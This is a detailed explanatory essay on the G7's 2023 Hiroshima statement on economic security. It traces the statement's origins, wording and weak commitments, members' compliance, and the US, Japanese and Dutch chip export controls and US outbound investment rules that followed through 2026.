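# The G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Statement on Economic Resilience and Economic Security (2023)

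## What the statement is and how it came about

The G7 Leaders' Statement on Economic Resilience and Economic Security is a four-page political declaration. The leaders of seven large industrial democracies and the European Union issued it on 20 May 2023, at their annual summit in Hiroshima, Japan. Economic security means protecting a country from harm that others can do through trade, investment, technology or supply chains. The leaders promised closer cooperation on export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed items abroad or require a licence for it. They wrote that measures on outbound investment, the money a country's investors put into foreign companies, "could be important". They also launched a platform to respond to economic coercion, which is the use or threat of trade or investment measures to make another country change its policy. The statement has no legal force,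 so it matters only if it changed what governments did. Some were already acting before it was issued, especially by restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China.

### The G7 and how it writes its texts

The Group of Seven consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part through the presidents of its Council and its Commission. Six of the countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, outside Paris, to coordinate policy after the first oil crisis, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The G7*. Canada joined a year later. Russia took part in what was then the G8 from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for violating Ukraine's territory. The group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). Each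 calendar year one country holds the presidency, hosts the summit and supplies the staff and money, as Japan did in 2023.

Each G7 leader has a personal negotiator, called a sherpa. Japan's was the diplomat Keiichi Ono, whose last weeks of preparation The Japan Times (2023) described. Kazuto Suzuki, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, explains the procedure in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the G7 has significance as a collective economic defense mechanism*. The country holding the presidency proposes the agenda and drafts the final communiqué, the summit's general document. The sherpas negotiate for about a year, and the leaders spend their time on whatever the sherpas could not settle.

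Ministers also meet and agree on texts in the months before the summit, and the leaders often reuse their wording. In April 2023 the G7 trade ministers promised to use their existing tools and develop new ones "as needed to deter and counter" coercive measures. Six weeks later the leaders made the same promise in almost the same words. Both passages appear in *Cooperation Among Like-Minded Countries on Economic Coercion*, a paper by METI, Japan's trade ministry.

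A joint text needs every leader's consent, and in 2018 Donald Trump refused to sign the communiqué. Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way* reports that Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the next summit, started from a blank sheet to avoid a repeat, and the leaders wrote a single page themselves. In May 2026, Nippon.com's *G7 Seen Skipping Joint Communique at June Summit* reported that negotiators were preparing for a second summit in a row without a general communiqué.

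Even a text that all G7 members accept is only a political promise. Suzuki states that the G7 is not an international organisation and that its decisions are not legally binding. No parliament ratifies them, no court can enforce them, and a government breaks no law by failing to act on them. To carry out a decision, a government needs its own statutes and licensing officials.

### Why Japan chose the subject

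Japan's parliament passed its own economic security law, the Economic Security Promotion Act, in May 2022. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How Japan is building on U.S. policy for economic security*, the act has four pillars: supply chains for critical materials, the security of core infrastructure, support for advanced technologies, and secrecy for patents with possible military uses. The first two also came first in the G7 statement a year later.

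The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a Tokyo think tank, traces the law's origins in *Significance and Issues of the Economic Security Promotion Law* (2022). The debate began with the contest between the United States and China for technological supremacy. The pandemic and a simultaneous shortage of semiconductors widened the debate. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and many Japanese companies had to suspend their business in Russia. Japan had been worried about China's use of trade since before these events. The Polish Institute of International Affairs counts China's 2010 halt to exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, as part of the background to Japan's search for partners abroad. Japanese industry relied on Chinese supplies of these metals.

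Reliance on Russian energy made the argument persuasive in Europe. Suzuki writes that European countries and Japan depended so heavily on Russian natural gas that they had to leave it out of their sanctions. European governments then began to see the same danger in their trade with China. Economic security was the main topic when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met German Chancellor Olaf Scholz in mid-March 2023, and Suzuki says the Germans wanted to learn from Japan.

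Suzuki was worried about France. Macron had gone to China in early April with about 50 business leaders and reportedly returned with deals worth $40 billion, including an order for 160 Airbus aircraft. Suzuki saw a general problem behind the trip: the more G7 members hold back from the Chinese market, the more any one of them can earn by stepping in. His admission of this problem carries some weight because he supports joint action and wrote to argue for it. The statement has no legal force, so it does not remove that incentive.

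### The session of 20 May, and what was new

The leaders discussed economic resilience and economic security for 80 minutes, starting at 12:10 p.m. on the summit's second day. The G7 Research Group's *2023 Hiroshima Summit Agenda* (2023) lists the session as a working lunch for G7 leaders alone, before the guests from India, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere joined. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's summary of Session 5 (2023), Kishida said that economic security was on a G7 summit agenda for the first time. The leaders also discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI, but the statement includes none of that discussion. The G7 handled AI separately, in what it called the Hiroshima AI Process.

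Economic security was a separate agenda item with its own document for the first time at Hiroshima, but the subject itself was less new. A year earlier, at Schloss Elmau in Bavaria, the G7 (2022) had put a short paragraph on economic security at the end of its communiqué's chapter on trade. The leaders committed themselves there to "ongoing strategic coordination" and said they would explore mechanisms to improve "assessment, preparedness, deterrence, and response" to threats such as economic coercion. At Hiroshima they repeated those four nouns in the same order and moved from exploring mechanisms to launching one, the Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion. The Elmau chapter also included the complaints about industrial subsidies and state-owned companies, and the joint stress tests of supply chains. The substantive additions at Hiroshima were the platform and the passages on keeping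 advanced technology out of foreign militaries and on outbound investment, two subjects the Elmau chapter did not cover.

### The seven parts

After a preamble that pledges support for the World Trade Organization (WTO), the G7's statement (2023) begins with supply chains. The leaders said the pandemic and Russia's war had exposed weak points, and they promised to form partnerships around the world for critical goods. They also promised to improve channels for dealing with shortages and to share what they learn from stress tests, in which a government works through an imagined disruption.

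The part on critical infrastructure mostly covers telecommunications (mobile networks, satellites, submarine cables and cloud computing). In it, the leaders reaffirmed that a government choosing equipment should weigh a supplier's political risks as well as the technical ones.

"Non-market policies and practices" is the G7's term for state intervention that distorts competition, such as opaque subsidies, favours to state-owned companies, and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. The leaders complained that such practices also make other countries dependent. They wanted to use existing trade tools, develop new ones, and push for stronger international rules. They also declared that attempts to use economic coercion to make G7 members or their partners comply would "fail and face consequences", and they set up the Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion.

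In a short part on digital practices, the leaders criticised unjustified rules that make companies store data inside a country, and laws that give governments access to data without safeguards. They also promised deeper dialogue to counter espionage and sabotage in supply chains. In the next part, they backed open, voluntary and consensus-based technical standards, the specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. The last part is about the leakage of critical and emerging technologies (governments' term for new technologies that matter to national security) and covers export controls and outbound investment.

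The statement's seven parts contain no deadlines, sums of money or tasks for specific ministries. The closest equivalent is in the communiqué of the same day, in which the leaders told their trade ministers to advance the discussion of export controls and coercion by October.

The leaders named Russia but did not mention China or AI. They mentioned semiconductors once, between critical minerals and batteries, as goods whose supply the G7 wants to secure. The statement gives no indication that the United States had begun to cut China off from advanced chips in October 2022.

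### China and de-risking

The G7's *Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023) formally adopts the statement and, in a later passage on relations with China, takes up several of the same themes: non-market practices, illegitimate transfer of technology, economic coercion, and advanced technologies that could threaten national security. The communiqué explicitly attributes the non-market practices to China. The White House made the link more explicit by putting "economic security issues" under the heading "United on China" in its account of the summit.

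The leaders also offered China reassurance alongside these complaints. They wrote that their policies were "not designed to harm China" and that a growing China that played by international rules would be in the world's interest. They were "not decoupling or turning inwards", but resilience required "de-risking and diversifying". De-risking means reducing dependence on China in sensitive areas while continuing to trade with it, whereas decoupling means cutting economic ties. Suzuki supports de-risking on the grounds that a complete break is unrealistic and companies would find ways around it, but argues that countries should still depend on China as little as possible for strategic goods.

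The formula was easy to agree on because it left open which dependencies to reduce and which technologies to protect. The communiqué refers to reducing "excessive dependencies" and protecting "certain advanced technologies", and the statement refers to a "clearly defined, narrow set" of sensitive technologies, but neither text defines these terms. The United States and France could therefore both sign while disagreeing widely about what they covered.

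### How to grade the verbs

In a text without legal force, the verbs are the best guide to how much the governments meant to take on. "We will" is the strongest form. "We will enhance resilient supply chains through partnerships around the world" is a promise of action, and an outsider can ask a year later what the governments did. (How much they must do is another matter, since almost anything can count as enhancing.)

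"We recognize" is much weaker because it only expresses a shared opinion. The leaders recognised that measures on outbound investment "could be important", so a member that never passed such a measure would still have complied with the statement.

The G7 members say they will "deter and, where appropriate, counter economic coercion", which leaves each government to decide when countering is appropriate. The statement also uses "as appropriate" three times, as well as "where necessary", "where feasible" and "corresponding to the circumstances of each country". Such phrases can remove most of the commitment from a "we will", so it is safest to judge how firm a commitment is by the weakest part of the sentence.

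### Did the members comply?

The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has published reports since 1996 on how well G7 members comply with their summit commitments. In the group's *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), Hazra and Bisagni count 653 commitments in the Hiroshima documents and score compliance with 20 of them, about 3 percent, for the year to 15 May 2024. Only one of the 20, on supply chains, comes from the economic security statement. The group scored none of the statement's commitments on export controls, outbound investment or economic coercion.

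Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the promise. The group averages the eight scores and also converts them to percentages, with +1 as 100%, 0 as 50% and −1 as 0%. The supply-chain promise averaged +0.88, or 94%, because seven members complied fully and Germany complied partially. The average over all 20 commitments was +0.91, or 96%.

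The scoring rules explain much of why these numbers are so flattering. To earn full marks in the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), a member had to take strong action through more than one partnership on critical minerals, semiconductors and batteries. Signing a trade agreement, entering negotiations or drawing up a plan to monitor supply chains counts as strong action, but merely attending meetings does not. Canada already had full marks in December 2023, based on evidence that included talks with the Nordic leaders and the president of Indonesia, a dialogue on minerals with France, and a memorandum with Japan on battery supply chains.

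The scoring does not measure whether Canada, or any other member, now buys its lithium or chips from more countries than before. The group counts what happens from the day after the summit, without checking whether a government would have signed the same memorandum anyway. The 94% is decent evidence that the members kept working on supply chains, but it cannot show that the chains became more resilient or that the statement caused the work.

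The following year, the G7 Research Group scored members on a broader promise from the summit in Apulia, Italy, which covered supply chains, tools against harmful practices and the safeguarding of critical technology in one sentence. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gave every member full marks. Because all three parts share a single score, under the heading of resilient supply chains, the result does not show how well members complied on technology controls alone.

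The G7 followed up its supply-chain promise most clearly on critical minerals. In 2025, under Canada's presidency, it adopted an action plan for them and set up a production alliance. At Evian in June 2026, the G7 leaders reaffirmed a roadmap towards "standards-based markets" for minerals and committed to coordinating their efforts with partner countries.

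## Export controls and the restrictions on chips for China

The statement ends with the G7 leaders' promises on export controls. The chip restrictions that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopted in 2022 and 2023 are the best test of whether those promises had any effect.

### What the leaders promised

The G7 leaders declared a "common interest" in keeping a "narrow set of technological advances" from strengthening actors who might threaten international peace. These are advances "assessed to be core" to military and intelligence capabilities. The leaders did not say who makes that assessment, so each government makes its own. The declaration did not commit any government to a particular control, but the leaders wanted controls that would not unduly affect other technology trade.

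The leaders next made a firmer promise, that they "will further strengthen multilateral efforts" on export controls so that nobody can exploit gaps in the protection of dual-use technology. This term covers goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. If the United States stops selling a chip-making machine to China but a Japanese company offers a similar one, the Chinese factory can change suppliers and the control has little effect. A gap also opens when a buyer in a third country resells a controlled item. The leaders did not identify any particular gap or ask any member to expand its control list.

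The G7 leaders also promised further action on exports and investment, but only "where necessary" and "corresponding to the circumstances of each country". Japan has major makers of chip-making machines, so controls on those machines reduce its sales. A member without such an industry can agree to the same controls without losing sales. The qualifications suit both kinds of member, because they allow Japan to cite its industry as a reason for doing less and allow the others to do nothing.

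Only the communiqué mentions chips as something to control. In it, the G7 (2023) leaders called export controls "a fundamental policy tool" and affirmed the importance of cooperating on technologies "such as microelectronics and cyber surveillance systems". They were worried that malicious actors would misuse these technologies and that research projects would leak them.

The wording is probably vague because the members disagreed. According to the consultancy Brunswick Group's *G7 2023* (2023), most members feared that the export controls the United States proposed would isolate the G7 and make it look hostile to Beijing.

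### "Small yard, high fence"

The "narrow set" closely resembles "small yard, high fence", the phrase that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used for American policy. The yard is the group of technologies that a government wants to protect, and the fence is the controls around them, which are strict enough that very little gets out. Because the yard is small, most trade is left alone, which makes the policy easier for allies and companies to accept. VOA reported that at Hiroshima, Sullivan listed export controls and outbound investment measures among the tools for protecting sensitive technology.

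The formula doesn't specify how big the yard should be. Advanced chips are useful for weapons and for much ordinary computing, so controls on them also restrict a lot of civilian trade. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the American controls have grown "in fits and starts" since October 2022. By November 2026 they covered computing time that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres.

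### Why the allies worked in smaller groups

Governments normally agree on which arms and dual-use items to control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that decides by consensus. Export Compliance Daily's *G-7 Summit Ends With Alignment on Outbound Investment Screening, Export Controls* points out that Russia, as a member, can block proposals, and that some current and former officials have called for a new regime. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries had little reason to expect its help in tightening controls.

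A Wassenaar Arrangement list has no effect until a member writes it into national law, so a few governments can restrict an item without the Arrangement by writing it into their own laws. A small group is quicker and needs only the countries that make the item. But countries outside the group, including those that goods pass through on their way to China, have no duty to enforce the agreement.

According to Brunswick Group, the United States obtained language at Hiroshima recognising "the central role of multilateral export control regimes". This fit poorly with American practice at the time, because Washington had made a private arrangement with two governments on chip-making machines.

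### The chip controls in order

The United States acted first, releasing rules on advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chip manufacturing on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It then called on Japan and the Netherlands, both home to major makers of chip-making equipment, to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Tighter Semiconductor Export Controls to Take Effect in July* (2023). Kazuto Suzuki, writing for the Institute of Geoeconomics, says that the three governments agreed "unofficially" in early 2023 to tighten their controls on this equipment. Because the agreement was unofficial, outsiders cannot check what each side promised.

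The Dutch government adopted its chip export restrictions in March 2023 "under pressure from the United States", according to *Dutch restrictions on chip exports set for September* (2023), an AFP report in 24/7 Space News. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions* reported that on 31 March, seven weeks before the G7 leaders met, Japan published a consultation draft that would add 23 kinds of advanced equipment to its control list.

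Japan issued its final rules on 23 May 2023, three days after the leaders adopted the statement, and they took effect on 23 July. The Washington think tank CSIS (2023), which translated the rules, stresses that they apply to every destination. However, Jiji Press reported that exporters need an individual licence from the trade ministry to ship to China, while they can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

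The Dutch order appeared in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2023), on 30 June. Exporters must state the machine's final destination and end user, and officials can ask for the sales contract. The order took effect on 1 September and covers exports outside the European Union, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to Introduce Supplemental Export Controls for Advanced Semiconductor Production Equipment* (2023). The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the measure as "country-neutral". Like the G7 leaders, both governments avoided naming China.

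The United States published its own revised rules on 25 October 2023. From 17 November, the new licence requirement for advanced chips also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

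The important decisions on chipmaking machines came before Hiroshima. Japan's draft rules of March covered 23 items, as did the final rules it issued in May after the summit. The Netherlands, which is not a G7 member and had no seat of its own when the leaders agreed on the statement, had also decided in March. The United States revised its controls after the summit, but it had begun that policy alone. The statement did not produce the Japanese and Dutch rules, though it may have made them easier to defend against Chinese complaints.

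### A Japanese machine and an American chip

Washington needed help with some controls but not others because, as Suzuki explains, American controls can restrict companies in third countries only if their products use US technology. For example, a Japanese company might design a machine that removes impurities during chip production, build it in Japan with Japanese parts and software, and sell it to a factory in China. The machine contains no US technology, so American officials have no say in the sale. Before July 2023, the United States could only ask Tokyo to act. Since then, the company has needed a licence from the Japanese trade ministry if the machine is on Japan's list.

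The United States can control AI chips that never enter the country through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Californian company designs an AI chip and a factory in Taiwan manufactures it, the company needs an American licence to sell the chip to China, and so does a dealer in Malaysia who wants to resell it to China.

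If China can buy the best chipmaking machines, it can eventually make its own AI chips. The American rule on chips would therefore become much less effective over time without the Japanese and Dutch rules on machines.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended US controls on foreign-made goods. It created new foreign direct product rules to impair the production of advanced chips and added controls on chip-making equipment. Foreign direct product rules still depend on a link to American technology, so they do not cover a purely Japanese machine.

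### Does restraint reward those who keep selling?

Suzuki worries that when one country restricts its sales, those that keep selling profit more. This concern applies especially to chip-making machines, where a handful of companies compete. When American suppliers lost Chinese customers in October 2022, Japanese and Dutch suppliers stood to gain them.

Japan and the Netherlands nevertheless adopted controls, which took effect nine and eleven months after the American ones. This counts somewhat against a simple version of the argument, but the United States pressed both governments hard, so the two cases do not show what they would have done if left to follow their commercial interests. The delay also gave Chinese buyers time to order machines before the rules applied. Because the rules require licences rather than ban exports, how much business the two countries gave up depends on how many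 licences they refused, which cannot be determined from the rules alone.

The Airbus order from President Macron's trip to China is compatible with de-risking, because no plausible reading of a "narrow set" of military technologies includes airliners.

The United States had organised the export restraint, and it also made the clearest retreat from it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This only partly fits Suzuki's argument, since the United States was not taking a market that its allies had abandoned. But he was right that export revenue tempts governments, and here the US government arranged to take a direct share.

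### Parallel controls and American reversals

The commitment held up better among the allies. From 2024, several of them adopted parallel national controls on quantum technology and advanced-chip items without waiting for agreement in Wassenaar. The Dutch government expanded its restrictions on chip-making equipment in September 2024, added controls on other dual-use goods, technology and software in October, and expanded the equipment rules again in January 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Netherlands* (2023). These steps come close to the leaders' promise to "seek to align our approaches where feasible". But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using this method before the summit, so the steps are weak evidence that the statement itself had an effect.

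American policy was much less steady. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on particular chips changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the American limits for China. The Trump administration halted its export in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The decision on the more powerful H200 followed Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea that October.

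In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from American buyers. The Chinese recipient must also check its own customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

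Two of these conditions protect American supply. The rule seems to ration China's access to the H200 rather than deny it. Allowing exports of up to half the American volume is hard to reconcile with the view that the chip needs strict controls.

Under the new policy, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government's 25% share would be about $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips, but she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters described the licences as part of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The G7 had no role in that agreement, although it concerned the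 technology that the leaders had singled out in their communiqué.

### Smuggling and rented chips

The United States can legally control an AI chip anywhere in the world, but it cannot monitor where every chip goes. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is roughly a million chips if each takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The exact number is unreliable because this is one firm's estimate of a trade that its participants hide, but even a quarter of it would mean that a large number of chips had evaded the controls.

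Suzuki's argument arguably works better for companies than for governments. He expected companies to look for loopholes as controls tightened, and scarcity in China raises the price a smuggler can charge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that in November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether American officials had mishandled the Megaspeed case, an investigation into chip diversion with links to Singapore and Nvidia. ABC News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December.

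A Chinese company can also rent chips without bringing them into China, for instance by paying a data centre in Malaysia and training its AI models there over the internet. The US government had already tightened its reading of the existing rules in May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had.

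On 19 November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls further with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security says is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 H200 chips, which score a little under 16,000 each. Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work among them.

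The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, a requirement Washington attributed to the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to keep serving them. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested, so disputes are likely. The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

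None of the five countries belongs to the G7. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials. The G7 leaders had promised to close this kind of gap through "multilateral efforts", but the United States tried to close it by extending its own licence requirements.

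The first effects were commercial. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. If so, the rule will increase demand for chips inside China, which will make smuggling them more profitable.

### Pax Silica

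The United States has built a separate group, Pax Silica, for wider cooperation on chip and AI supply chains. Italy joined in June 2026, according to *The Chip Enclosure* (Vargas, 2026), which treats the group as a way to shut China out of the industry. The United States and nine partners later signed a San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains. Plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) raises doubts about who will pay for them and who will monitor the results.

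Pax Silica has an advantage over the G7 in coordinating chip controls, because Washington can recruit countries for their place in the supply chain. The G7's membership dates from the 1970s and leaves out the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which are all needed to make the most advanced chips in quantity. However, Pax Silica's members still need their own laws and customs officers to enforce the controls and stop a shipment.

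## Limits on investing in sensitive technology abroad

An export control can stop an American company from selling an advanced chip to China, but it does not stop an American fund from buying a stake in a Chinese company that is designing its own chip. The Chinese company can spend the money on engineers and machines. An experienced investor may also sit on its board, introduce customers and help it hire. Ordinary business help like this does not need an export licence, though some technical advice does.

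Outbound investment controls address this gap by barring a country's investors from putting money into certain foreign companies, or by requiring them to report such investments. American lawyers call the US version "reverse CFIUS", after the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) uses the nickname.

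### Objections to the controls

Other investors may replace those a government blocks. In 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round at Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, and the US Treasury contacted Benchmark about it, according to Foreign Investment Watch. Manus already had money from the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firm HSG. If the Treasury had blocked Benchmark's investment, Manus could probably have raised the sum elsewhere.

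Supporters of controls answer that investors bring more than money. President Biden's order on outbound investment pointed to "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This argument is fairly strong for a venture capital firm that helps run a start-up, but weak for a pension fund that buys a few listed shares. American and European officials seem to accept the distinction, since the US rules exempt many stock purchases and the EU's review leaves out non-controlling stakes that investors hold only for a return. The argument is also somewhat weaker when a large Chinese technology company such as Tencent is already an investor, because it can offer managers and customers too.

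Controls also cost investors money because investors have to find out what a foreign company makes, who controls it and sometimes how much computing power it has used. If only one country restricts its investors, their foreign competitors gain, which is the problem Kazuto Suzuki saw in export restraint. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that Treasury is worried about American drug companies losing access to Chinese innovation while European firms keep theirs.

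The remaining objection is that these limits could harm trade. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* warns that even a non-binding European review may undermine free trade and the free movement of capital. Japanese officials had a similar worry before the Hiroshima summit.

### From Niigata to Hiroshima

US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen raised the idea of restricting investment in China on 11 May 2023, at the G7 finance ministers' meeting in Niigata, Japan. She said the US government had long considered such restrictions and had been discussing them with its G7 allies, according to Reuters' *Yellen says G7 members looking at how to counter China's 'economic coercion'*. She promised that any American measure would be "narrowly scoped" and would complement export controls and the review of inbound investment. She thought coordinated action would work best.

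Her colleagues were less keen. Japanese government officials were sceptical of investment controls because they could badly damage global trade and Japan's economy, according to Reuters' *G7 finance chiefs debate reducing supply chain reliance on China*. Germany, which also trades heavily with China, did not want to be seen forging a G7 front against Beijing, a concern that went beyond investment controls. Jeremy Hunt, the British finance minister, wanted the G7 to counter Chinese coercion but did not mention investment controls.

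The ministers left the American idea of limiting investment in sensitive technology abroad out of their communiqué of 13 May. Kajimoto, who covered the meeting for Reuters, saw a potential rift over how hard to press China and noted that 22% of Japan's exports went there.

A week later the leaders revived the idea in a weak form, recognising that "appropriate measures designed to address risks from outbound investment could be important" as a complement to controls on exports and inbound investment. The idea that such measures would complement existing controls is close to what Yellen had argued in Niigata. The quoted wording probably made the sentence acceptable to Japan and Germany, because a government could sign it while believing that no such measure was appropriate for its own investors.

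American officials made the leaders' sentence on outbound investment sound stronger than it was. One senior official told reporters that the members had agreed "to explore outbound investments" and to watch closely for investments that could help China's military, Export Compliance Daily reported. The sentence contains no promise to do either. The same official conceded that countries would have to "decide for themselves" what to do, and added, "We're no different." Only days earlier, a Treasury official had said that the administration was still debating its own scheme, so the vague wording also suited the United States, which had no finished policy for the others to copy.

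### The American order and the Treasury rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, less than three months after the summit. It identified China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and covered three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and certain AI systems. Treasury published the detailed rules in November 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. The United States would probably have acted without the G7 statement, since members of Congress had been pressing for such an order before Hiroshima and Yellen had described a long internal debate.

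The rule bans nearly all covered investments in quantum computing, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). For chips and AI, the rule bans investments only in the more sensitive activities and requires investors to report some of the rest. It applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including foreign branches. An American who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct the fund into a deal that would be banned for an American, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

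For AI, the rule depends on a system's purpose and how much computing went into its training, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). Investors must report a deal if the company develops a system trained with more than 10²³ operations. The deal is banned if the training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Some uses are covered however much computing the training took. For example, the rule bans investment in AI intended for military use or mass surveillance, and it requires investors to report deals involving AI for controlling robots.

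### A deal between the two thresholds

Suppose a fund in California wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private AI developer in Hangzhou. The developer trained its largest model, a general-purpose chatbot, with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 30 times the threshold for reporting and about a third of the threshold for the ban.

The fund first has to make reasonable enquiries about the company, including its computing and its customers. It must drop the deal if it learns that the developer is building a version for the Chinese military, or that the developer trained the model mainly on genetic sequences, because 3 × 10²⁴ is over the lower threshold that applies to biological data. Otherwise the fund may go ahead without permission, but it must notify Treasury within 30 days after closing. The developer may therefore have the $20 million before any official learns of the deal.

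If the fund fails to report, the maximum civil penalty is the greater of about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, according to FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance*. Here that would be $40 million. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited investment. If the developer moves to a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the fund cannot join the next funding round.

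Small deals can bring penalties too. The U.S. Treasury fined an American company $200,000 in July 2026 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), an automated digest of news reports.

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. It is hard to tell from this how many deals the rule prevented, because funds that drop a deal do not file a notification.

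### The law of December 2025 and the proposed ban on AI investment

Biden's successor could have revoked the order at any time. Congress made that harder on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence bill. A president can no longer cancel the programme by executive order, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*. But the president can still exempt activities in the national interest, and the law lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it.

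The law adds hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the three original sectors. It also extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. Congress authorised up to $150 million to carry it out. Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Skadden, so enforcement may be more limited than the law allows for.

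Treasury must write new regulations before any of this takes effect. It proposed them on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December, and the law requires a final version by 13 March 2027. Until then, the 2025 rule applies.

The proposal would abolish the computing thresholds. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury dropped them because the technology is moving too fast for a single measure to identify advanced models. The proposal would instead ban investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, which the Trump administration now calls a "super intelligence system". The definition includes software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The Californian fund's deal would therefore be illegal, as would a stake in a company with far smaller models.

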